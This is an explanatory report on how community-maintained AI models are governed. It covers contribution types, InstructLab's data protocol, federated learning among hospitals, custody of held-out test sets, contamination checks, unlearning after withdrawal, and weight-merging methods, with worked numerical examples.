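# Governing community-maintained AI models: release criteria, versioning and review of contributed updates

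## What a community-maintained model is and why it needs release rules

A community-maintained AI model is a shared model whose new versions build on contributions from people or institutions outside a single team. Some are small and specialised, like the chess program Stockfish's neural network, which volunteers have been improving since 2020. Others are language models, or medical models that several hospitals train together.

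The idea of a community-maintained model comes from open-source software, where anyone may propose a change to shared code, and maintainers, the people with the right to accept changes, decide what goes into the next version. A model's maintainers cannot read a proposed change the way a programmer reads code, so they need other criteria for accepting or refusing it. Contributors and users need to know those criteria in advance.

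### What a model is made of

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and they determine what the model does. Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized language model from Meta, has eight billion weights.

Training sets a model's weights. It starts from roughly random numbers, runs the model on an example, measures the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. One step is $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$, where $w$ is the whole list of weights, $L$ is the error, $\nabla L$ is the slope of the error with respect to each weight, and $\eta$ is a small step size. Training a large model takes a very large number of these steps. Developers call the first, expensive round pretraining. Fine-tuning repeats the process from finished weights, using a smaller set of examples to suit the model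 to a particular job.

A released model is a set of weights that its makers have frozen and published, normally with the code needed to run it and a page of documentation. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that developers often call a release open when they have shared the weights but withheld the rest, including the training data. Community members who have only the weights can train them further, but *Project Greenhouse* (2026) points out that they cannot rebuild the model from a different mix of data or try another architecture, because those changes need the original materials and recipes.

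What people can contribute depends on what the project has opened up. The most common contribution is data, either new examples or corrections to old ones. Someone who knows the field may propose a change to the training recipe, which includes choices such as the data mix and step size. Others lend computers or write evaluations that expose a weakness. Some contributors do the training themselves and submit changed weights, either a complete new set or an adapter, which is a small set of added weights that alters the model's behaviour while the rest stay fixed. A reviewer can read a data file or a recipe, but can't check changed weights this way because they are just numbers.

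### Raffel's proposal

Colin Raffel's *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software* (2023) is the fullest early statement of the case for maintaining models jointly. Raffel, a machine-learning researcher, compares pretrained models with Python. If Python had never changed after its first release, it would have no Boolean variables, sets or Unicode, and it would lack thousands of bug fixes supplied by volunteers. People use a pretrained model unchanged until a better one comes along, even when its faults are well known. Because pretraining is so expensive (Raffel cites an estimate of millions of dollars for GPT-3), a few rich teams made most of the popular models, and most researchers had no part in designing them. Joint efforts such as BLOOM, a multilingual language model, had shown that people wanted to take part, but there were no mature tools for continuing the work after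 release.

Raffel named four things that software developers have and model developers lacked, the first of which is small updates. A programmer's change to a large program may be ten lines long, and version-control software stores only those ten lines. Ordinary training changes every weight at every step, so sharing an update means sharing the whole model. Raffel pointed to several partial remedies: compressing updates or sending them less often, training only an adapter, dividing a model into submodels that contributors can replace separately, and building models that consult a data store that people can edit directly.

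Merging separate contributions is harder for models than for software. Two programmers who start from the same version and change different files can usually combine their work automatically, and the software flags any conflicts. Two people who train the same model separately end up with two complete and different lists of numbers. Averaging the lists works surprisingly often, and Raffel calls it a strong baseline, but the average can perform worse when the contributors trained on different kinds of data, as they very often will have in a community project.

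The third gap is in testing. Software projects run automatic tests on each proposed change. In 2023, the standard way to judge a pretrained model was to fine-tune it on dozens of tasks and measure each result, so one proposed change could require dozens of training runs. Raffel suggested reusing earlier fine-tuning work or building models that perform many tasks directly, so that testing only requires running the model. The second approach has since become normal practice for language models, so this gap has narrowed the most. Raffel's last item was a system of version numbers to show users how much a new version differs from the old one.

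Nearly all of this concerns tools. Raffel assumes that maintainers exist and asks how they could decide whether to accept a change. The proposal leaves open who the maintainers should be and what happens when contributors disagree with them.

### Why software practice does not carry over directly

Suppose a contributor to an accounting program changes the line that sets the sales tax rate. A reviewer can see the old and new rates, look up the correct one, and search for every other part of the program that uses the rate. The reviewer can also ask the line's author about it.

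Suppose the contribution is a fine-tuned copy of a model with eight billion weights. At two bytes per weight, that is 16 gigabytes of numbers, many of them slightly changed, with no labels to show which ones matter for French grammar. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the explicit human logic of code with model behaviour shaped by data and optimisation. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) argues that this affects collaboration, because people can attribute a line of code to someone and argue about it, whereas weights hide the individual choices that produced them.

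A change to weights is also hard to confine. Consider a toy model with output $y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, where $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$. A contributor notices that the input (1, 0) gives 2 when it should give 3, and fixes this by raising $w_1$ to 3. This also changes the output for two inputs the contributor never checked: (1, 1) now gives 4 instead of 3, and (5, 2) gives 17 instead of 12. In a real network, billions of weights contribute to the output, and the side effects of a careful update are often slight, but nobody can rule them out by inspection. An adapter only partly helps, because it limits how many numbers are new but can still affect the output for any input while it is switched on.

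Testing a model also differs from testing ordinary software. A function that sorts a list has a right answer for every list, so a single wrong answer proves a bug, but no one expects a model that outlines tumours to be right every time. Raffel quotes the software-engineering researcher Christian Kästner, who asks whether a model is "acceptable" rather than "correct". Acceptability depends on the use and on who is judging. Suppose the current release handles 900 of 1,000 test scans kept out of training properly, and a proposed replacement handles 920. The replacement succeeds on 50 scans that the current release gets wrong, but fails on 30 that it gets right. For most users that is progress, but a hospital whose patients resemble the 30 would be right to refuse the update. More testing will not settle the disagreement, because both sides accept the numbers. Somebody has to decide beforehand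 which uses count and how much loss on one is tolerable for a gain on another. Otherwise, people who want a particular update can wait for the results and then pick the measure that favours it.

Mistakes in a published model are also hard to undo. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the release of weights as irreversible because copies remain in circulation even after a hosting site removes a faulty model. Developers who build on the model inherit its flaws. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can repair it for all its users at once, but the publisher of open weights can only offer a corrected version, which many users may not install. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, followed 323 open-source projects that use pretrained models and found that their developers changed models about a third as often as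 they changed ordinary software libraries. The developers tended to add new models and leave the old ones in place.

### How seldom open models change

Raffel complained that pretrained models are "never updated", and data from the same year suggest that most are rarely updated. Castaño, Franch and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face*, examined more than 380,000 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, using data from November 2023. The site records every change to a model's files as a commit. Of all the models, 71% had fewer than five commits, and the median was three. Half of the intervals between commits were 27 minutes or shorter, which suggests people were uploading files in one sitting rather than returning to improve a model.

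If anything, these numbers overstate how much the models change, since a corrected typo in the documentation counts as a commit just as new weights do. Scripts account for most of the very high totals, and some save the weights after every training step. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024), a later study by the same group, separates commits from releases, which are stable versions that the makers have packaged for use. It covers over 200,000 commits but only 1,200 releases across more than 50,000 models, or roughly one release for every forty models.

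Those studies describe a much smaller site than today's. By the end of November 2026, Hugging Face held more than three million public models, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix). Averages over so many models are also open to objection, because most of the models were never meant for wide use. Hugging Face (2026) reports in its spring survey of open-source AI that the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of all downloads. Maintenance and use are correlated in the 2023 data, where the better-maintained sixth of models averaged 11,390 downloads each and the rest averaged 241. These data don't show whether maintenance attracts users or results from having them.

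Choksi and colleagues argue that people consume open models more than they build them together. Of 1,122,334 models on Hugging Face between May 2022 and December 2024, only 8.5% had received even one comment or pull request (a formal proposal to change the files). Activity on a model lasted 43 days on average and involved about two people. Larger communities faded faster, whereas popular software projects tend to last. When interest in one model collapsed, users moved on to the next, which Choksi and colleagues compare to a software project suffering a hostile fork (a breakaway copy that takes the community with it) every 50 days. They attribute this to incentives, since a team with limited computing power gets more from training a new model than from repairing an old one, and outsiders are left with little to improve except the documentation.

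Work on models also happens outside Hugging Face pages, as Choksi and colleagues acknowledge. In *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025) also examined the GitHub repositories that hold training code for 325 families of language models. Developers on GitHub worked on things like code quality and performance, while changes on Hugging Face dealt largely with descriptions, data handling and setup. In the most common pattern, found in 39.4% of families, activity on the two sites barely overlapped, and often continued on one after it had stopped on the other. The study compared the timing of changes, not their content, but its findings suggest that improvements to the code may never reach the published weights.

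People also collaborate on things other than models. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large online forum for people who run open models on their own machines, and found members pooling effort on datasets, evaluation frameworks and the software that runs models. Many people also adapt existing models. Hugging Face's spring survey describes a shift from using finished models toward making new ones out of them, and by late 2026 people had built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family alone. This participation weakens the picture of a passive audience, but it does little for Qwen itself, because a derivative is a separate model and its changes reach the original only if the owner adopts them. Owners need not consult anyone about their models. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025), which compares open projects, records that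 Meta makes the decisions about Llama and offers no public forum for them.

The 2026 surveys count models, downloads and derivatives, but not how often anyone changes the weights of an existing model. The figure of six weeks' engagement in Hugging Face's survey comes from Choksi and colleagues, so the direct evidence stops in December 2024. It is good evidence that joint maintenance was rare, but weaker evidence about why. Raffel attributes the rarity to missing tools, while Choksi and colleagues attribute it to the nature of models themselves, and low activity is consistent with both explanations. One case in the second study is evidence against a purely pessimistic reading. Geneformer, a model of gene activity that one person maintains on behalf of a research consortium, attracted many contributors, whose pull requests included substantial technical work. Its users had a lasting scientific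 interest in that particular model, and the maintainer answered their requests.

### One shared model or a collection

People also use "community" for a looser arrangement in which many contributors each publish their own model in a common place. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps one family that grew from a single IBM model to include 146 derivatives. No one had to choose among them, since a collection can keep several answers to the same problem and a poor entry harms only the people who pick it. The maintainers of a shared model have to choose which contributions to accept, because each one they accept reaches every user of the next version.

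The host of a collection can also set different standards for different sections, which isn't possible with a single set of weights. Google's TensorFlow Model Garden separates official, research and community models. *AI Exchange Platforms* (2025) argues that this separation protects Google's reputation, lowers the cost of oversight and attracts more contributors, because the community section has lower requirements.

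This report returns to five cases, which fall on both sides of this line. Stockfish is the clearest example of one shared model. Volunteers train replacement networks and lend computers to play test games, and a new network normally replaces the current one only after passing a statistical test against it. InstructLab, which IBM and Red Hat started in 2024, asks contributors for short files of sample questions and answers, which software uses to generate training data for a shared language model. The BioImage Model Zoo is a collection where laboratories publish, in a common format, their own networks for analysing microscope images. Marin, a project begun at Stanford, develops language models in public. Hospital consortia use federated learning, in which each site keeps its patient data and sends only model updates to a coordinator, which combines them.

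### The path of a contribution

Projects that maintain one shared model divide the work differently, and in some an automatic test does much of what a committee does elsewhere. In outline, a contribution travels from submission to release like this:

1. A contributor submits data, a training recipe, computing power, an evaluation or changed weights, and states the origin and licence of the material.
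2. Maintainers check the submission against the project's written rules. For data these form the data protocol, which covers format, labelling, origin, licence, privacy and testing.
3. The project trains or merges the contribution into a candidate, a version that nobody has yet accepted for release.
4. Testers run the candidate and the current release on the same held-out test set, made up of examples that neither version met in training.
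5. A review committee compares the results with the release criteria, which it fixed before testing began, and accepts the contribution, rejects it or returns it for more work.
6. Maintainers publish the accepted candidate under a new version number, record what changed, and keep the previous version available in case the new one proves faulty.

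## Agreeing the rules for contributed data

A data protocol sets out what a contribution must contain and what the project may do with it before anyone submits data. InstructLab, the language-model project, published its rules and the contributions it accepted, so anyone can compare them. Its format is now a historical example, because on 2 September 2025 InstructLab (2025) announced that it was splitting into separate components, mainly as a toolkit for tuning models. A week later, its owners archived the repository that held the contributions.

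### InstructLab's format, clause by clause

Contributors to InstructLab place their question-and-answer files in a tree of subject folders that roughly follows the Dewey Decimal library system. A file for teaching a skill, such as finding rhymes, needs at least five sample questions with the answers the model should give. A file for teaching facts must point to a source document and include five passages from it, with at least three questions on each.

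Without a fixed file format, software may misread what people meant. InstructLab's files use YAML, a plain-text format in which the one-word answer "Yes", if left unquoted, can reach the training data as the logical value True. An automatic check catches many formatting errors. For medical images, the clause has to cover how the hospital takes the picture as well as the file type. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, warns that hospitals use different MRI sequences and inject contrast dye at different times before a CT scan, and that such differences can make a model less accurate.

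Label definitions set out what counts as a right answer. Without them, two careful people can label the same case differently, and the model learns from both. InstructLab, for example, received many jokes and poems early on, but its reviewers could not agree on what made a good one and worried about "unconsciously biasing our model", so they stopped accepting both. InstructLab's folder names matter too, because they go into the prompt for the language model that generates the training data, and a file in the wrong folder can produce examples of the wrong thing.

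Medical projects can't drop a subject just because experts disagree about it. *Federated Learning in Endodontics*, on AI for root-canal dentistry, recommends shared diagnostic criteria, several readers for each image, and a procedure for settling disagreements. Label quality is also hard to judge. In *Assessing Impact of Data Quality in Early Post-Operative Glioblastoma Segmentation*, models that outline brain tumours did worse as label quality fell, but the experts who rated that quality agreed poorly. Some of the apparent decline may therefore come from errors in the labels used for scoring.

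Under the origin clause, contributors state where their material came from. If a source turns out to be wrong or stolen, maintainers need this record to find the contributions that used it. InstructLab requires an attribution file giving the title, link, licence and creators, with a link to the exact revision where possible. The file on the black-capped chickadee includes a revision link, so a reviewer can read the same Wikipedia text that the contributor read. Contributors also sign a Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement borrowed from Linux, to certify that they have the right to submit the work.

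A licence clause prevents a project from training on material that its users may not use. InstructLab accepts third-party content only if it is in the public domain or has an open licence that allows commercial use and modified versions. Its automatic check confirms only that the attribution file exists and isn't empty. One accepted file, which teaches the model to list synonyms, names a licence that forbids commercial use. Its contributor seems to have written the examples personally, so the rule on third-party content may not apply, but a company that wants to sell a model trained on them still has a legal question that a reviewer could have settled with one message to the contributor. Software could do more of the licence checking. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (Kassem, Banks and colleagues, 2025) describes Croissant, a standard for dataset metadata that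 lets owners state their conditions of use in a form that programs can read.

Personal data is easiest to deal with before submission. InstructLab's checklist forbids it, and software scans each file for personal data, abuse and sexual content, but doesn't scan the source documents that the file points to. Deleting private data from the repository may not be enough, because a determined person can still find the old version after a clean-up, according to *Triaging contributions*, the project's guide for reviewers.

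Each skill originally needed at least three examples. A note in the guide dated 12 March 2024 raises the minimum to five, and a standard reply tells contributors that the examples should overlap very little. With too few examples, the generating model may copy an accidental feature of them. The minimum is only a rough safeguard, since the synonyms file has six examples but five are about the word "attend".

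Duplicates cause a related problem, because repeated material counts several times in training. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a large translated training set, cites evidence that removing duplicates makes models memorise less and improves their quality. InstructLab's checklist has no item for duplicates, although its reviewers could reject examples that were too repetitive.

The last clause covers the right to withdraw. Without it, there is no agreed way to settle a dispute between a contributor who changes their mind and a maintainer who has already trained on the data. InstructLab's certificate leans towards permanence, since contributors agree that InstructLab may keep a public record of the contribution indefinitely, including the personal details in their signature.

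In May 2024, early in the project, InstructLab also took factual contributions only from Wikipedia, capped them at 50, and asked people to register and wait for an email before submitting. Wikipedia has a known licence and a public history of every page, so checking a contribution's origin and licence was almost automatic. But Red Hat was then inviting experts from non-technical fields to contribute on anything from Beyoncé to professional law, and a lawyer with a better source than Wikipedia couldn't use it. The final version of the rules still had the Wikipedia restriction.

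### When nobody sees the pooled data

InstructLab's reviewers could open every file, but in a hospital federation patient records stay at each site, so no reviewer can check the combined data for mistakes. The protocol has to require each site to check its own data in the same way, and a contract has to make that requirement binding.

*Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) recommends a written Federation Agreement. The agreement states each party's role under data-protection law, who may access the code, data descriptions and models, and how quickly a committee must answer access requests. It also sets conditions for patients who withdraw consent, hospitals that leave, and incident reporting. The partners should decide in advance which rights and duties continue after a hospital leaves, and agree on the data standards before large-scale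 training begins.

Common feature definitions are the part that most easily goes wrong unnoticed. A feature is one of the measurements a model takes as input. Suppose five hospitals train a model with a single weight, which scores a tumour by multiplying its diameter by $w$, and the correct score is twice the diameter in centimetres. Four hospitals record centimetres and learn $w = 2$. The fifth records millimetres and learns $w = 0.2$. The coordinator averages the five:

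$$w = \frac{4 \times 2 + 0.2}{5} = 1.64$$

A tumour of 3 cm should score 6. The combined model gives 4.92 at the four hospitals that followed the convention of recording size in centimetres, and 49.2 at the fifth, which uses millimetres and enters 30. Each hospital's own model was right for its own records, so none of them would have found the fault by checking only its own data.

Gorkhali and Shrestha (2026), in *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare*, warn of this kind of mismatch and advise coordinators to record which versions of the model and the data definitions each hospital uses. Their paper is a literature review, so it doesn't measure how much damage a mismatch does. Ellrott and colleagues say that honest differences between sites can affect a model in much the same way as deliberate corruption.

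Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) report in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* that, in a real federation, wrong labels at one site caused low scores on that site's own data but did not harm the shared model. Having more sites probably helps. With 50 hospitals in the toy example instead of five, the same mistake would lower the weight only to 1.964. But the team discovered subtler faults only after training, so a good average score is poor evidence that every site's data is sound.

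Hospitals can find many mismatches before they use any patient records. Ellrott and colleagues suggest starting with two sites and an open or artificial dataset, and planting faults in it, such as missing values that only one site writes as "N/A". If the shared software fails to detect a fault, the partners can correct the definitions while that is still easy.

### Who holds the test set

The held-out test set also needs an owner, but none of the main headings that Ellrott and colleagues propose for a federation agreement covers this. Contributors shouldn't hold the test set because they could train on it, deliberately or by accident. Maintainers who choose the training recipe are also a poor choice, since they can keep adjusting the recipe until it suits those examples. The safest custodian is someone who neither contributes nor chooses the recipe, and who runs each candidate on the test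 set and returns only the scores.

Hospitals should also keep local test sets. A central set may contain few patients like those of a rural clinic, and Gorkhali and Shrestha point out that a good overall score can hide a decline at one hospital. But a hospital that picks its own test cases can choose easy ones, so local results work better as a supplement to the custodian's results than as a replacement.

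Test examples can enter contributed data by accident. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of open language models, lists three routes: web pages that quote test questions, synthetic data generated from those questions, and public datasets that include the test portion. A project like InstructLab is exposed to all three, because its contributors draw on public sources and its software generates more data from whatever they submit.

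The usual check for contamination looks for runs of text that appear in both the test questions and the training documents. The *K2-Horizon* team split each test question into every sequence of eight consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words), stored a numerical code for each sequence, and searched the training documents for the same codes. Rare sequences counted for more than common ones, so a stock phrase was less likely to get a document flagged. The highest contamination rate they found in any part of the data was 0.026% of documents.

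That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the method can't find a question that someone has reworded or translated. Suppose the test asks how many rolls a baker has on 12 trays of 8, and a contributor writes a question about twelve shelves of eight books each. The arithmetic is the same, but the two questions share no run of eight words. *MultiSynt/MT* deals with translation by checking the English documents before translating them, but rewording is harder to deal with.

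In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 for examples equivalent in content to test questions. Every problem in one programming test had at least one equivalent, as did 76% of the problems in another. When they ran standard overlap checks on the matched pairs, no single check removed more than 6.5% of them. One training set also contained at least 49.5% of a logic test word for word, an error that the Olmo team has since fixed.

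These results are compatible with the tiny rate in *K2-Horizon*. Equivalents were also rare in the Olmo data, at about 4 in 10,000 items, but a test has so few questions that a small number of documents can cover most of them.

When Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on reworded questions at that natural rate, accuracy on a reasoning test rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, even on questions that had no equivalent in the training data. In related experiments, scores on a second, comparable test stayed flat, which suggests that the models had learned little beyond the style of the first test. The comparison is weak, because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on the second.

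A custodian does better to collect test examples separately, from people who are not contributing training data, and to replace some of the examples from time to time. A common alternative is to train on half of one contributor's collection and test on the other half, but the two halves are so similar that the score may rise without the model becoming more useful.

### What withdrawal can and can't undo

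Deleting a contribution from the repository doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on it. For example, if training sets a model's only weight to the average of the data, contributions of 2, 4 and 9 give a weight of 5. If the contributor of the 9 withdraws it, the weight stays at 5 until someone retrains the model on 2 and 4, which gives 3.

A maintainer could remove a contributed number from an average exactly by subtracting it from the total and dividing again. This method doesn't work for neural networks, because every training step starts from weights that earlier examples have already changed. Leaving out one early example would have changed all the later steps.

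Retraining from scratch without the withdrawn data solves the problem completely, but it is the most expensive remedy, and *The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes it as often impractical to repeat for each request. In a federation, it requires every remaining hospital to take part again. If the withdrawing hospital joined late, the partners can shorten the retraining by returning to weights saved just before it joined and repeating only the later rounds. Ellrott and colleagues advise partners to practise this before they need it.

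Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished weights to resemble what retraining without the withdrawn data would have produced. *Position* (2026), a paper about misuse of the term "unlearning", gives the standard definition. Training involves chance, so retraining without the withdrawn data could yield a range of models, each with some probability. Unlearning is exact if it yields the same models with the same probabilities, and approximate if the two distributions differ by no more than a stated amount. Teaching a model to refuse questions about the withdrawn data doesn't meet this definition, because the data's influence may still be in the weights.

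Approximate methods need less computation, but contributors will find the result hard to verify. *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that researchers mostly judge these methods by outward behaviour, such as accuracy on the forgotten examples. That can mislead, because a model may answer wrongly and still retain traces of the data. It may also answer correctly after perfect removal, since, as *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) explains, a retrained model can get withdrawn examples right by generalising from the others. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) found this in a federation, where some of a departing site's examples were so similar to those at the remaining sites that even the retrained model did not fully forget them. Maintainers can therefore promise in a protocol to remove a contribution's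 influence, but they shouldn't promise that the model will no longer recognise similar cases.

The remaining option is to keep contributors' parts separate from the start. A method called SISA divides the data into portions, trains a sub-model on each, and combines their answers. If five equal hospitals each have their own sub-model and one patient withdraws, only that hospital's sub-model needs retraining, which takes about a fifth of the computation needed to retrain all five. If a whole hospital leaves, the partners drop its sub-model and retrain nothing. But each sub-model learns from only a fifth of the patients, which weakens it most on rare diseases, often the reason for forming a federation. The partners also have to choose this design before training, because they can't easily divide a model that has already learned from all the data.

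For most projects, the sensible promise is to stop using withdrawn data at once and to leave it out when they next train from scratch, by a stated date. Some federated software makes it easy to stop using the data. Fed-BioMed, one of the systems Kassem and colleagues describe, lets a hospital revoke a dataset at any time. This prevents further training on the data but doesn't change existing weights. Projects also can't remove the data's influence from copies of the model that people have already downloaded, and the protocol should include this limit so that contributors know about it before they sign.

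### A one-page protocol for five hospitals

Suppose five hospitals want to share a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. A university that contributes no training data holds the test set, which includes X-rays of patients from all five hospitals. Their protocol, invented for this example, fits on a page.

| Clause | Rule |
|---|---|
| File format | Front-view X-rays at original resolution. The lowest pixel value means black. |
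| Labels | "Collapsed lung" means that two radiologists saw it independently. A third settles disagreements. "Suspected" is not a label. |
| Origin | Each hospital records the scanner, the dates and the version of its dataset. |
| Licence | The partners may train on the images and publish the model. Nobody may try to identify a patient. |
| Personal data | Images stay on site. Each hospital removes names and any writing on the image before training. |
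| Minimum quantity | 1,000 images, at least 100 of them showing a collapsed lung. |
| Duplicates and test overlap | No image appears twice, and no patient appears in both training and test data. |
| Withdrawal | Training on withdrawn data stops at once. The partners retrain without it within six months. Published copies remain in circulation. |

To check for overlap without exchanging names, the hospitals turn each patient's national health number into a code, using a secret key that the university doesn't have. The university compares these codes with the ones attached to its test images.

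The fourth hospital submits a description of its dataset: 1,400 images, 160 of which show a collapsed lung. The dataset meets the format, origin, licence, personal-data and quantity clauses. But 11.4% of its images are positive, well above the other hospitals' rates. The hospital may just treat more emergencies, so the coordinator asks how it assigned the labels. The hospital took them from old written reports and counted 31 "suspected" cases as positive, which breaks the labelling clause. The university then finds that the dataset also breaks the overlap clause, because nine patients, with 18 images between them, are also in the test set. Another hospital had treated them first and later transferred them.

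The coordinator returns the submission and gives both reasons. Two radiologists at the hospital reread all the images, and a third settles their disagreements. They confirm 12 of the suspected cases, reject the other 19 and change no other labels, which leaves 141 positives. Removing the 18 overlapping images, four of them positive, leaves 1,382 images and 137 positives. Both figures are still above the minimums. The hospital resubmits the dataset under a new version number, and the coordinator admits it to the next round of training.

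## Forms of update and how they are combined

The fourth hospital will contribute to the shared model through a federated update trained on its X-rays. Contributions can also reach the weights by five other routes. The route determines what reviewers can inspect, what resources testing requires and whether maintainers can remove the contribution later.

| Route | What reviewers can inspect | Cost of testing | Later removal |
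|---|---|---|---|
| New data, then central retraining | Every example | A training run, then tests | Retrain without the data |
| Changed training recipe | Every line of the recipe | A training run, then tests | Restore the old recipe and retrain |
| Adapter | Its size and the layers it alters | Tests only | Switch it off |
| Full set of changed weights | Which weights moved, and how far | Tests only | Return to an earlier version, or subtract the change |
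| Federated update | Often only the combined result | A training round at every site, then tests | Return to a round before the site joined and repeat the later ones |
| Expert module | Its size, and the model's behaviour with and without it | Tests only | Drop the module, if the rest of the model stayed fixed |

Where the table gives "tests only", the contributor has already paid for the training.

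### Reading a contribution before testing it

The effects of new data or a changed recipe are hard to predict without training a model. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on mathematics examples alone averaged 25.8 across seven kinds of task. Mixing in general instruction data raised the average to 36.8, and even the mathematics score rose, from 33.6 to 41.9. The same change to a coding model raised its average from 32.8 to 38.5 but slightly lowered its coding score. A reviewer could read this change quickly but would have to train each model to find out its effect.

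An adapter takes much less effort to test. The most common kind, LoRA, leaves a layer's weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer uses $W + BA$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix $W$ holds about 16.8 million weights. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, the adapter adds only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Reviewers can at least see which layers it alters. Maintainers who have merged an adapter into the main weights can still subtract it, as long as they kept a copy and nobody has trained the model since.

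Stockfish accepts complete networks. According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a guide for contributors, people upload a network to the project's testing site under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. The file name includes 12 characters of a code calculated from the file's contents, so two different networks are very unlikely to share a name. The contributor then points a copy of the program at the new network and tests that copy in fast games and slower ones. A successful network replaces the old one outright, so nobody has to merge anything. But if two people separately improve the same network, the project can't adopt both improvements unless one person starts again from the other's version.

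Federated updates can be the hardest to inspect. *Federated Learning on the American Science Cloud using APPFL* (Li, Chunduru and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for US national laboratories to train models together. The APPFL software offers secure aggregation, which lets a coordinator combine the updates without seeing any one laboratory's contribution. This protects confidential data but also prevents the coordinator from checking a suspicious update and makes it harder to use averaging rules that resist outliers.

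### Averaging weights and adding differences

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated averaging, originally for mobile phones. The coordinator sends the current weights to the sites, each site trains on its own data for a while, and the coordinator averages the weights that come back. Each site counts in proportion to its number of examples:

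$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the set of weights that site $k$ returns, $n_k$ is the number of examples at that site, and $n$ is the total number of examples across all $K$ sites.

Suppose three hospitals with 1,000, 600 and 400 scans start from a single weight of 2.0 and return 2.4, 2.0 and 1.5. Their shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the new shared weight is

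$$0.5 \times 2.4 + 0.3 \times 2.0 + 0.2 \times 1.5 = 2.1$$

If the third hospital leaves immediately, a coordinator who has kept the returned weights can average the other two and get 2.25. After another round this no longer works, because the other two hospitals have trained from 2.1, which the third helped to set. The coordinator also may not have the old weights. McMahan and colleagues saw no reason to store updates after applying them, and thought discarding them was better for privacy. Li and colleagues want the coordinator to save the shared model after every round, with a record of which sites took part. If a late joiner then leaves, the partners can use the saved weights to shorten the retraining.

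Averaging also depends on the models starting from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits, each on a different set of 600 examples. When the two networks started from different random weights, their average performed badly. When they started from the same random weights, the average had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either network alone. One reason for the difference is that two networks can do the same job with their internal units in a different order, so averaging them position by position mixes unrelated units.

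Contributors who have separately fine-tuned the same published model already share a starting point. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) describes how to combine their work. For each contributor, maintainers subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights, and then add the differences to the base:

$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda \sum_i \tau_i$$

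The number $\lambda$ scales the changes before they are added to the base model. For example, suppose the base has two weights, (2.0, 1.0). Ana's fine-tuning gives (2.3, 1.0), a difference of (0.3, 0), and Ben's gives (1.9, 1.4), a difference of (−0.1, 0.4). With $\lambda = 1$, the merged model is (2.2, 1.4). With $\lambda = 0.5$, it is (2.1, 1.2), the average of the two fine-tuned models. Federated averaging also adds the differences to the base, but scales each one by its site's share of the data. To remove Ana's work from the first merged model, maintainers subtract (0.3, 0), which gives Ben's version, (1.9, 1.4).

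Maintainers who merge contributions as they arrive also have to account for the order. Gillespie (2026), in *Conflict-Free Replicated Data Types for Neural Network Model Merging*, shows that averaging in pairs gives a different result for each grouping. If three contributors propose 0, 4 and 8 for the same weight, averaging the first two and then averaging the result with the third gives 5, while starting with the last two gives 3 and averaging all three at once gives 4. Of the 26 merging methods that Gillespie tested, only adding differences avoided this problem, but it counts a contribution twice if someone submits it twice. Gillespie proposes keeping every contribution, sorting them in a fixed order, and recomputing the merge whenever the collection changes. This makes it simple to remove a contribution, but the project has to store all of them.

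### Git-Theta and the storage of changes

Storage is one of the problems Raffel raised in the 2023 proposal. *Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2023), which Raffel helped to build, addresses it by extending Git, the version-control program most software developers use. Git's usual add-on for large files, Git LFS, stores a complete new copy of a model after any change. Git-Theta divides the model into parameter groups, such as the weight matrix of one layer, and stores only the groups that have changed.

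When a contributor saves a new version, the software compares each group with its previous version. It ignores tiny rounding differences, which would otherwise make untouched groups look changed. If a group has changed, the software stores the smallest description of the change that it supports, such as the two thin matrices for a LoRA update, or the positions and new values of the changed weights when an update alters only a few. To reconstruct a version, the software works back through the history and applies the stored changes in order.

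If two contributors have changed different parameter groups, Git-Theta can combine their work automatically. If both have changed the same group, the user can keep either contributor's version, average the two, or go back to the version before both changes. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every group, so two fully fine-tuned models conflict in all of them.

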